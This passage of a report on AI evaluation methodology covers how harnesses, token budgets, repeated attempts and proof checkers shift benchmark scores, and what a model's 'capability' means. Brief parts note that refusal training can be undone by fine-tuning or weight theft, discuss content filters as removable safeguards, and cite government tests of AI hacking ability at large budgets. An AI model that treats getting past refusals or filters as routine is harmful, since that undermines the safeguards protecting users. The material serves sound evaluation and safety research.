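| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.9%, 84.3% | 82.7%, 80.9% | 82.7%, 84.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.1% | 79.3% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66.6% | 71.5%, 70.3% | 69.7% |

Comparing each pair of harnesses on each model gives twelve differences. For eight of them, the 90% interval lay entirely within five points of zero. The other four all involved OpenCode and one of the Qwen models. Liu and Han originally set the margin at ten points and tightened it to five after the runs on this larger set, but this choice does not affect the intervals. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points (interval −0.9 to +1.2), although Claude Code sends the model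 about twenty times as much text in its opening instructions and tool descriptions.

They also counted how many problems changed between success and failure. On the hard set, rerunning the same model in the same harness changed 13% of outcomes at the median. Changing the harness also changed 13%, while changing the model changed 26%. The same model tended to edit the same files in any harness. On a scale where 1 means identical sets of files, two reruns scored 0.80, two harnesses 0.79 and two models 0.74.

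If each harness had its own strengths, it should outperform the others on the same problems each time. Liu and Han checked this for the two Qwen models. In 12 cases, only one of two harnesses solved a problem in the first run, and only one solved it in the second. It was the same harness both times in 5 cases and a different one in 7, about what chance would produce. Hardy and colleagues, by contrast, estimated an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varies more with the harness than with the model. Their data cover many more kinds of task and harness but contain few reruns, whereas Liu and Han's test used only two models and 45 problems. It remains unclear whether harnesses have consistent strengths on tasks other than software repair.

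The exceptions differed in direction. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode trailed the other harnesses by 8 to 9 points. The likely reason is its limit on the length of a single response. OpenCode ended 34 attempts when a response reached the limit, and 33 of them failed. Claude Code's limit cut off responses in 52 attempts, but Claude Code prompted the model to continue, and only one attempt failed because of the cutoff. When Liu and Han raised OpenCode's limit on 73 affected problems and ran each twice, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. That fits the explanation, but the rise could still be due to chance.

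With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard set, OpenCode was the best of the three harnesses, solving 27 of the 45 problems in each run, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. On the larger set, the two were less than two points apart. How OpenCode compared with the other harnesses therefore depended on both the model and the problem set, and a test with only Qwen3.8-27B would have made it look like a poor harness.

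A single run can be misleading even on a large set of tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored almost the same in all three harnesses in its first run on the larger set. In the second run, it scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Across both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant. An experiment of this kind would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time with 45 problems, but would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five with 445.

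METR had faced a related criticism, that its simple harnesses might make models look weaker than they are in commercial products. In February 2026 it compared those harnesses with Claude Code and Codex. It measured the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. Neither product gave a significantly longer time horizon. The comparison could have missed a modest advantage, but it counts against the claim that METR's harnesses made these models look much weaker than they are.

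Liu and Han's findings support the view that competent harnesses are nearly interchangeable for most models on software repair. But all three harnesses are mature products that many people have already improved, so the findings do not show that a less developed harness would work as well. The choice of benchmark may also have reduced the differences between harnesses. Dan and colleagues note that it had become hard to rule out that models had trained on older SWE-bench problems, and a model that has memorized a repair depends less on its harness.

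### Why the results conflict

Some apparent harness effects come from faults in the adapter, the code that connects a harness to a benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study by Zheng and colleagues in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. That 54-point difference is twice the spread between the study's five harnesses. Smaller faults are easy to miss. OpenCode normally downloads its search program when it first needs it, which fails without internet access. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved five more of the 45 hard problems in OpenCode after Liu and Han preinstalled the program. Dan and colleagues lost 13 attempts because two harnesses used a different version of a program than the grader did. A competent user could repair such faults, so the lowest scores in a harness comparison need the closest inspection before anyone uses the spread to show how much harnesses matter.

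Chance explains many of the smaller gaps. In Liu and Han's first run of HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent solved 26 of the hard problems and OpenCode solved 21, but in the second run all three harnesses solved 24. But chance cannot explain HAL's gaps of 34 points or more, or Qwen3.8-27B's collapse in Goose.

The effect of a harness also depends on the type of task. OpenCode was the worst of three harnesses for Qwen3.8-27B on software repair, but the best of seven for the same model on Harness-Bench's general tasks. On the 26 Harness-Bench tasks with images or other non-text material, Kimi K3 scored 28.1 in Codex and 72.7 in OpenClaw. On a spreadsheet benchmark, Liu and Han found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores varied by no more than two points across their harnesses. A harness should matter most where it controls something the model can't replace, such as the ability to view an image or, as in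 ARC-AGI-3, a record of earlier reasoning. In a software repository, a model with a command line can search, edit and run tests without specialised tools.

The step limit may partly explain why Zhang, Xu and colleagues found large effects on the same benchmark where Liu and Han found small ones. They stopped each attempt after 50 steps, while Liu and Han allowed 300. In mini-SWE-agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 141 steps on the hard problems. A tight limit penalises any harness that needs extra steps to recover from mistakes, while a generous limit lets the model make up for the harness's weaknesses.

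Stronger models often depend less on the harness. In Harness-Bench, models with higher average scores had scores that varied less between harnesses (rank correlation −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen3.8-27B). This may be partly a ceiling effect, since a model that already solves 97% of the problems has little room to improve. The pattern can reverse when models have more room. On Harbor-Index, where no system solved more than 28%, the three strongest models gained the most from their developers' harnesses. This may be because their developers trained them with those harnesses, or because only a strong model can benefit from better tools.

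Interaction is the hardest of these causes to remove, because better adapters and more reruns don't eliminate it. Liu and Han found another example when they switched off the reasoning that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B writes before it answers. Its success rate on the hard problems fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent and rose slightly in the other two harnesses, by amounts that chance could explain. An average over all three would have shown a small loss without showing that it came from mini-SWE-agent. Interaction also means that a tester can't apply the five-point bound from Liu and Han's experiment to a new model. The tester has to run that model in more than one well-connected harness and repeat at least one of the runs.

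### What the harness does to cost

Harnesses that solve about the same number of problems can differ greatly in cost. Liu and Han calculated the cost of each attempt from its token use and the developer's list prices. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard problems, an attempt in Claude Code cost 3 to 4 times as much as one in OpenCode. Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode in 36, a difference that could be due to chance, so each solution cost 4.28 yuan with Claude Code and 1.36 yuan with OpenCode. With Claude Opus 5.5 on the same problems, the cheapest and most expensive harnesses differed in cost by less than 10%.

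A run's token use depends on how much the harness sends to the model at each step and how many steps the model takes, and both vary by harness. At every step, the harness sends its instructions and tool descriptions, which take about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent, along with whatever history it keeps. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent still used the most tokens of the three, because the model took 141 steps there, compared with 104 in Claude Code, and the history grew with every step.

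The harness's effect also depended on the model in other experiments. Dan and colleagues report that Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved problem in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in every harness. In Harness-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol cost nearly three times as much to run in Nanobot as in OpenClaw and completed fewer tasks in full.

New versions of a harness can also raise the cost without improving the results. Liu and Han cite a study by Ben Sghaier and colleagues in which token use nearly doubled over 35 consecutive releases of one harness, but the score did not rise significantly. In Liu and Han's own test with Claude Opus 5, a year-old release of Claude Code solved 34 of the 45 hard problems at 44% of the cost of the current release, which solved 35 or 36. Much of the saving came from the old release leaving extended reasoning off by default.

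These differences affect scores whenever a test has a fixed token budget. A harness that uses twice as many tokens per step reaches the limit after half as many steps, so two harnesses that score the same under a large budget can score differently under a small one.

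## Larger budgets, repeated attempts and outside checks

Even with the same model and harness, the score depends on how much computing the tester allows. If the tester stops every attempt after a million tokens, a model that needs two million fails. Raising the limit in steps produces a curve of scores, whose shape varies with the model and the type of task. The tester can also use extra computing to run many separate attempts at the same task, but these help only if there is a way to identify an attempt that succeeded.

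### Seven benchmarks at larger budgets

In June 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published a study of these curves, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). The study tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks: TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs), FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (specialist questions from many fields) and HealthBench (medical conversations that a language model marks against doctors' criteria). It also reused AISI's earlier results from two sets of hacking tasks, which brought the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks, although only two models ran on all seven.

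All the models on the five main benchmarks used the same simple harness, with three changes to the usual way of testing:

1. **Larger budgets.** Each attempt could use between 5 and 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark.
2. **Compaction.** The harness compacted the history when it passed 130,000 tokens.
3. **Repeated answers.** The model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. In half of the attempts, the harness told it whether each answer was correct. In the other half, it learned only that its answer had been saved.

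To plot success against token budget, McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens each attempt had used when it first reached a correct answer. An attempt that first succeeded at 3 million tokens counts as a failure at every smaller budget and a success at every larger one, so one long run gives results for every smaller budget.

The table compares the top of the budget range in published tests with the largest budget in this study. The gains are averages over the six models.

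| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure is uncertain. It comes from only 12 problems, and McFadyen and colleagues give it a margin of 11 points either way. The newer models may also have seen some of these public problems in training.

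Budgets matter for software too, but the gains on the two software benchmarks were small because the usual budgets there were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a post from July 2026, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on these two benchmarks by about 25%. Performance on Humanity's Last Exam improved by about 22% with budgets of up to 5 million. AISI does not say whether these are percentage points or proportional increases. Either way, a tester who stopped at 1 million tokens would have missed much of what the models could do with software, while one who used the top of the published range would have missed very little.

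Models also do better on hacking tasks with larger budgets. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a separate study of seven models, found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no plateau. For about 8% of AISI's narrower hacking tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. An attempt with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average, so ordinary users can afford such budgets. Testers pay far more because they need to run many tasks, with several attempts at each.

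### How to read a rising curve

On the narrower hacking tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. A simple example shows what follows from this pattern. Suppose a model scores 40% with 10 million tokens and gains 10 points for every tenfold increase in budget. Its score at budget B is then

score = 40 + 10 × log₁₀(B / 10 million)

The score reaches 45% when the logarithm equals 0.5, which happens at 10 million × √10, or about 32 million tokens. If a policy sets a threshold at 45%, the model is below it with 10 million tokens and above it with 40 million. Each doubling of tokens adds about three points, so each additional point takes more tokens than the last. Reaching 55% would take about 316 million tokens.

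No curve can rise like this forever, and a tester needs some way to tell whether it has flattened. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score y at the largest budget with the score at half that budget:

slope at the cap = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

They treat a curve as nearly flat if this slope is below one point per tenfold increase. The model in the example scores about 37% at 5 million tokens and 40% at 10 million, so its slope at 10 million is 3/0.301, or about 10 points per tenfold increase. The score of 40% is therefore only a lower bound. In the real data, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

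A flat curve may still be caused by the harness. To save money, McFadyen and colleagues had a second language model end any attempt in which the first kept submitting equivalent answers. In runs without feedback, this rule ended more than 90% of attempts on every main benchmark except TerminalBench, well before the tokens ran out. A harness that pushed the model to try a new approach might have kept those curves rising.

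Part of the rise on long tasks occurs because longer tasks need more computing. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why models use more computing. They may take on tasks that would also take a person longer, or they may use more computing relative to what a person would cost for the same task. AISI found strong signs that task length matters. Across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, the fewest tokens used in a successful run grew roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, and an hour-long task took millions. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a failure on one may only mean that the tester stopped the attempt too early.

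### Tasks where extra tokens add little

A model that runs out of tokens would not necessarily do better with a larger budget. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that hit its limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises. In the paper's simulations of a range of budgets, a limit of 5 million brought almost no benefit. The model was probably spending its tokens on approaches that led nowhere.

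Longer reasoning can even lower a model's score. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two models with 32 billion parameters on 60 competition mathematics problems, with reasoning budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. Accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens and then fell. Both models were small and had no tools, so the result is weak evidence about frontier models that can run code to check their work.

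AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can test its own work, for example by running a program, and helps little where feedback is weak or missing. This may explain much of the difference between benchmarks. The results of *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) fit this explanation. The paper compares Cybench with a benchmark of defensive investigations, in which the model searches security records for signs of an attack. Larger budgets raised success on Cybench but made no meaningful difference to the investigations, where models often missed a key clue and then spent the extra money on more searches.

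*Beyond Success Rate* also shows why a small gain from a larger budget can be a good sign. It used completed Cybench attempts to calculate what each model would have scored with a limit of $0.80 per task. Spending beyond that limit added 18.8 points for Claude Opus 4.8 but only 2.6 for GPT-5.5, which had already solved most of its tasks for less than $0.80.

### Whether newer models gain more

AISI concludes in its July post that newer models gain more from extra computing than older ones do. The evidence is good on hacking tasks and mixed elsewhere. For each benchmark, McFadyen and colleagues measured how many points a model gained per tenfold increase in tokens, once it had begun to solve tasks and before its score levelled off. They then calculated the rank correlation between this slope and the model's release date.

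| Benchmark | Models | Correlation of slope with release date |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow hacking tasks | 10 | 0.94 |
| FrontierMath | 6 | 0.60 |
| TerminalBench | 6 | 0.60 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 6 | 0.20 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 6 | 0.07 |
| HealthBench | 6 | −0.07 |

With only six models, a correlation of 0.60 or stronger in either direction would occur by chance about one time in seven. The hacking result is much harder to attribute to chance. The claim that newer models have steeper curves is plausible on two of the other benchmarks and has almost no support on three.

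There is stronger evidence that newer models score higher at the largest budgets, with HealthBench the main exception. McFadyen and colleagues traced these gains mostly to newer models solving harder tasks and more consistently solving the tasks within their reach. Token savings were less regular, appearing on four of the six benchmarks they analysed.

Newer models also gained less from splitting a budget into separate attempts on all five main benchmarks. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did slightly worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. So newer models seem to have an advantage because they make better use of a single long attempt, which is where a small token limit hurts most.

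### Why AISI still compares models at 2.5 million tokens

Despite these findings, AISI gives every model the same small budget when it tracks progress in hacking over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, sets the limit at 2.5 million tokens per task. It estimates each model's time horizon at an 80% success rate, whereas METR's comparison uses 50%.

AISI limits the budget to keep results comparable between older and newer models, and to restore some difficulty to tasks that have become too easy. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, but without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. Even with the limit, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time.

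AISI acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. In its July post, it estimates that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the time horizon of the best current models from about 2 hours to about 14. The higher figure is less certain because it is longer than any task AISI had in May.

The limit also affects the estimated rate of progress. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Giving every model the same budget makes comparisons fairer, but the gap between models still depends on which budget the tester picks. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing models at matched budgets over a wide range.

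The tester should also report how much of the budget each model used. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) points out that a budget is a maximum, so two models with the same budget can use very different amounts.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is

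1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

At least one of the model's 20 answers is correct 64% of the time, but the user still needs to know which one to trust. Picking one at random still succeeds only 5% of the time. A majority vote probably won't help either, because a correct answer that appears about once in 20 attempts is rarely the most common one.

With a perfect checker, the system would reach the full 64% success rate. If the checker accepts every correct answer but also 5% of wrong ones, and the system submits the first answer that passes, the success rate is about 45%. If the checker accepts 20% of wrong answers, the rate falls to about 21%, which shows that a mediocre checker can remove most of the benefit of repeated attempts.

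The calculation also assumes that every attempt at the task has the same 5% chance of success. But a model can average 5% across a benchmark by always solving one task in 20 and never solving the others, and then 20 attempts at each task will leave its score at 5%.

McFadyen and colleagues tested how much separate attempts add by comparing one long attempt with ten attempts that each used a tenth as many tokens. They counted the ten attempts as solving a task if any one of them succeeded.

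| Benchmark | One long attempt | Any of ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |

The largest gains came on the two benchmarks where a user would find it hardest to recognise the right answer. A patient given ten pieces of medical advice can't test them the way a programmer can test ten code repairs. The gains reflect how often a good answer appears among the ten, so a real system that had to pick one would achieve only part of them.

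Marking errors probably inflate the HealthBench figure as well. In this comparison, an answer counted as a success if it scored above 0.38. When McFadyen and colleagues checked the marks against two stronger language models, 17% of answers had scores more than 0.2 too high and 18% had scores more than 0.2 too low. They argue that these errors cancel out, which is true of an average, but counting the best of ten attempts favours the errors that raise a score. *The Capability Frontier* warns more generally that a single run can underestimate what models can do, while taking the maximum of several noisy runs overestimates it. For example, if 20 runs each have a true success rate of 50% on 100 tasks, the best of them will score about 59% by luck alone.

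Feedback during an attempt has a similar effect. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing further submissions raised success by 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was correct and by 9.3 points without it. Such feedback is unavailable when nobody knows the answer. Even the 9.3-point gain is generous, because the study gave credit for any correct submission, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or only the last submission in attempts without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks, but not on SWE-Bench Pro, where models tended to keep a correct answer once they had found it. In a small pilot, using a language model to choose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

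### Three systems that search for answers

Some developers build a single system that searches for answers and chooses among them. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, describes one for visual puzzles, and *AI co-mathematician* (2026) presents one that Google built for mathematicians. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, paired models with a program that checks proofs and ran them on unsolved mathematics problems. The three differ in who or what decides whether an answer is good.

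| System | Comparison score | Score with more search | What selects the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land's puzzle solver | 54.2%, best single model | 72.9% | Three language-model judges |
| AI co-mathematician | 19%, its underlying model alone | 48% | Reviews within the system |
| GPT-6 Astra on Erdős problems | 2 of 68, one attempt at up to $300 | 5 of 68, repeated and larger attempts | A proof checker |

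ARC-AGI-2, the benchmark Land used, is an earlier benchmark in the same series as the ARC-AGI-3 games. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A solver gets two guesses. Land's system produces up to 29 candidate answers, some by reasoning in text, some by working from images and some by writing code. Three judges then read all the candidates and the reasoning behind them. Each judge gives two points to its first choice and one to its second, and the two answers with the most points become the guesses.

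In ARC Prize's official test, Land's system scored 72.9% at $38.99 per puzzle, the highest verified score at the time. The best single model, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 54.2%. Land combined models from different companies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search. Some of the 18.7-point gain may come from one model solving puzzles that another could not.

In Land's own data on the 120 public puzzles, the judges solved seven more instances than a majority vote over the same candidates, for 13% of the total cost. Roughly, they added at most about six points. If the official puzzles are similar, most of the overall gain came from having many varied candidates from several models, and would have remained with a simple vote to choose among them. The judges were particularly good at finding correct answers that only a minority of candidates had reached.

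Neither the vote nor the judges can select a correct answer if no candidate has one. In one public puzzle, where coloured particles inside a shape like a spaceship have to move to its nose, all 29 candidates were wrong. Land also found that extra computing helped when it produced different ideas, but that asking the models to refine their answers step by step made results worse because the candidates became too similar.

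Google's co-mathematician allows a closer comparison with its underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, the model alone scored 19%, while the co-mathematician solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48%. Epoch AI ran the test, and Google's developers could not have steered the system towards the answers because they saw neither the problems nor the system's work during the test.

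The 29-point gain is good evidence that a system can solve many problems that its model usually fails on its own. The cause of the gain is less clear. *AI co-mathematician* attributes it to parallel lines of investigation, compulsory reviews and tools, but does not separate their effects in this comparison. Parallel investigations presumably also use far more tokens than a single attempt. To isolate the benefit of Google's design, a tester would have to give Gemini 3.1 Pro the same number of tokens in a simple harness. The system also solved three problems that no earlier system had, but failed two that earlier, weaker systems had solved.

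FrontierMath Erdős separates the parts better. It consists of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose from questions Paul Erdős posed or popularised. All were open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, and a program checks every step. The program accepts a proof only if it settles the exact conjecture stated, so a lucky guess or a persuasive but faulty argument gets no credit.

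Five models each had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, and the other four models resolved none. All five used the same harness, so the harness alone cannot explain the difference. Two successes would normally be too few to show that one model is better, but Astra resolved these two conjectures in every attempt, six of six for one and four of four for the other. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain why the other models failed on them.

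Adamczewski and Bloom found little sign that the harness's more elaborate features mattered. These features let a model delegate work to copies of itself and search 476,000 mathematics papers. Neither improved accuracy over a basic harness on a similar benchmark of open conjectures.

The researchers then gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets and some with changes to the harness. It resolved three more conjectures, one in two of four attempts and the other two in one of three attempts each. All four successes cost more than $300, ranging from $363 to $1,384. More attempts at the official limit might therefore have produced none of these proofs, and the larger budget probably mattered at least as much as the repetition. For 56 other conjectures, 172 attempts produced no proof. The chance of success clearly varied widely between problems, so applying the formula for independent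 attempts to the average score of 3% would not predict the results of repeated attempts.

Searching further was also expensive. The official run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per resolved conjecture. The extra attempts brought the total to over $220,000 for five conjectures, or at least $44,000 each.

An accident in the official run shows another difficulty with measuring budgets. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the harness used an older model's prices, which were about half as high. Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated the costs and excluded one success that had cost $405. But when Astra had actually spent $300, the harness still showed it about $140 remaining. A model that can see its remaining budget may pace its work to fit, so applying a spending limit afterwards does not exactly reproduce an attempt made under that limit.

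The proof checker makes it safe to try many times, because no number of attempts will get a false proof accepted. It also makes the task harder, because a model may find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean, especially if the argument relies on results that nobody has yet formalised. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an earlier Erdős problem that an OpenAI model resolved. The written proof was 18 pages long, and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. Because the benchmark tests skill at formalisation as well as mathematical ability, a score can greatly understate a model's mathematical ability.

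The 3% score soon became a poor measure of what AI systems could do with these problems. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to the benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Epoch AI keeps these apart from its official scores because a list of published proofs does not show how a model would do with one attempt and $300 per problem.

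## What a capability figure for a model can mean

GPT-6 Astra's 3% on the Erdős problems is a correct score for one attempt, a $300 limit and one harness, and it changes when these conditions change. According to the three-step argument from fixed weights, such changes show that a model has no capability of its own. The evidence partly supports the argument's first step. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 changed by about 36 points between harnesses while its weights stayed the same, but scores from mature software-repair harnesses usually differed by little more than scores from repeated runs. The second step is weaker. It is the premise that a property does not belong to a thing alone if it changes while the thing stays fixed.

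### Dry sugar and the second step

A dry sugar lump is soluble, and dropping it into tea doesn't make it more soluble. Philosophers call solubility a disposition, a property that a thing displays only under certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives the simplest analysis, which is that an object is disposed to do something in certain conditions if it would do it if those conditions occurred. Dry sugar counts as soluble because it would dissolve if it were put in water.

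The argument fails on either reading of its second step. If the step covers only the property that actually changes, it is plausible, but it then applies to whether the sugar is dissolving and to the model's score, so nothing follows about solubility or capability. If a change in how a property shows itself also counts as a change in the property, the step is false, because it would imply that solubility does not belong to the sugar.

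Language models also have abilities that they don't normally display. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) collected 300 stories and solutions to problems from three models, and none relied on a miracle or an unexplained coincidence. The models could produce such content when given prompts designed to draw it out. This follow-up was exploratory, and inventing a miracle is easy, so it provides little evidence about difficult abilities. But the study does show that 300 ordinary outputs can contain no trace of something a model can do.

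The sugar example does not prove that capability belongs to the model, because some dispositions may depend on a thing's surroundings. Jennifer McKitrick gives the example of vulnerability in *The metaphysics of dispositions* (1999). An object can stop being vulnerable, without changing in itself, if someone builds a fortress around it. Seungbae Park disputes her definition and examples, and names three philosophers who hold that every disposition depends only on the thing that has it. If capability resembles vulnerability, the argument's conclusion could still be true.

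Stating the conditions removes much of the disagreement. A glass packed in padding would not break if someone struck it, but it is still true that it would break if struck without the padding. Similarly, Astra would score 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3 at maximum effort in the Provider Adapter and 62.7% in the Standard harness. Both facts hold whichever harness the model is running in, as long as the weights, harnesses and games stay the same. The many figures of the relational reading can therefore all be facts about one model. The remaining dispute is over which conditions people mean when they speak of "the model's capability" without naming any.

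### What a model would do if it tried

Harding and Sharadin offer the most detailed answer. They identify a language model with its weights and architecture, and treat everything else as background conditions, including the prompt, the harness and the method for choosing each token. They regard this boundary as largely a convention. If every evaluation uses the same piece of software, it makes sense to count it as part of the model. An especially complex harness can also create a new model.

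They use the example of Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. One correct guess does not show that he has this ability, because he has to succeed reliably. He still has the ability in a badly lit room, even though he may fail there. But if he has only memorised which of the test vases are genuine, a perfect score is no evidence that he can detect forgeries. Asking only whether a model succeeds reliably under some conditions deals with the first two points but not the third.

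Their definition therefore adds a condition about trying. A model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. Its output counts as an attempt at addition, for example, if the best explanation of that output is that the model was aiming to add, which doesn't require a mind or an intention. To test this, the evaluator changes the input in ways that matter to the task and in ways that don't, and checks that only the changes that matter alter the output.

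Suppose a user asks "What is 23 + 34?" and the model answers 57. If it is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, and rewording the question should not. Suppose instead that the prompt begins with an instruction to output 57 whatever the user asks. The answer to 23 + 34 is still correct, but the model will also answer 57 to 24 + 34, so it is following the instruction rather than adding.

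An evaluator using this method asks a model many questions under several sets of conditions, discards outputs that were not attempts to answer, and looks for conditions under which the rest are reliably correct. For example, if a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and answers 54 of the other 60 correctly, its ordinary score is 54%, but its success rate when it tries is 90%. The second figure can mislead if the model attempts only the easy questions, and Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions.

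Enhancements can change whether a model attempts a task or how likely an attempt is to succeed. Worked examples in a prompt help partly by getting the model to attempt the intended task rather than another, while chain-of-thought prompting makes an attempt more likely to succeed. Training a model to refuse harmful requests makes it attempt them less often but usually leaves the ability in place, which is why a little further fine-tuning can bring the behaviour back.

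One objection concerns a model whose refusal training works so well that no prompt could make it attempt to write hate speech. It would seem natural to say that the model had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin suggest that the account could be amended to require some action that the model has a real probability of taking and that would lead to success if tried. This gives a sensible answer for people who use the model through its developer's service. It is less helpful if someone steals the weights, because the thief can fine-tune away the refusals. On this account the result is a different model, so a safety tester has to consider what both models can do.

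A second problem is that, under this definition, a model can get credit for work done by its harness. Harding and Sharadin describe an imaginary model, UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random, and they say it has very few abilities. But suppose a harness gives UNIFORM addition problems and keeps drawing answers until a checking program approves one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a one-token answer would take 50,000 draws on average, and the system would add correctly every time. Its final answers would also pass the test for trying, since the approved answer changes when a number in the problem changes and stays the same when only the wording changes. Harding and Sharadin could reply that this harness has created a new model, but they give no precise rule for when that happens.

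Limiting computation removes most of this problem. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines capability as the targets a system can reach within given limits on its work and input. With at most 100 draws, UNIFORM would solve only about one addition problem in 500. Wang and colleagues required a minimum success rate in their study of reinforcement learning, which also excludes lucky guesses.

Researchers also disagree about whether success under one favourable set of conditions is enough to show a capability. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) say that a capability is present only if average performance over a range of questions and prompts stays well above a baseline and holds up when the wording changes slightly. A skill that appears with only one prompt in a thousand can count as a capability under Harding and Sharadin's definition, but under this one it would be latent at most. The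 average is more informative for a customer who writes ordinary prompts, but performance under the best conditions matters more for safety, because an attacker can keep using the one prompt that works.

Averaging over harnesses is harder still. Some philosophers say an object has a disposition if it would display that disposition in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is extremely difficult to say how to count and weight those cases. There is also no natural set of all possible harnesses, so a model's average score across harnesses depends on which ones the tester includes.

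### Five cases and a swap test

A tester can find out how much of a result comes from the harness by changing one part of the system at a time. They can run a much weaker model in the same harness, and run the original model with the feature being tested removed from the harness. The invented scores below show three possible patterns.

| Feature of the harness | Strong model without it | Strong model with it | Weak model without it | Weak model with it |
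|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the model's notes | 30% | 60% | 5% | 8% |
| Calculator, on long sums | 40% | 98% | 10% | 95% |
| Contains the answers | 30% | 100% | 5% | 100% |

Keeping notes helps the strong model far more than the weak one, because the quality of the notes depends on the model that writes them. The calculator and the stored answers raise the weak model's score almost to the strong model's, so the high scores are weak evidence of either model's ability. The test can mislead, because a weak model may be unable to operate a complicated harness that does contain a solution, and two models of different ability can both score near 100%. Using several replacement models and harder tasks reduces both risks.

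On the system reading, a harness that deletes the model's notes creates a different system from one that keeps them, so the scores with and without the notes are both correct. On the revealing reading, deleting the notes hides an ability that the model still has. The ARC-AGI-3 results fit the revealing reading well, because the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserved was the model's own, and a similar harness did not make GPT-5.6 Sol nearly as good as Astra. Still, the lower score is the right one for predicting how a product that deletes notes will perform.

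Harding and Sharadin analyse content filters in a similar way. If a filter blocks every harmful answer, the model keeps its general ability to produce such answers but lacks the ability in that deployment. A company can rely on this inability only while the filter stays in place.

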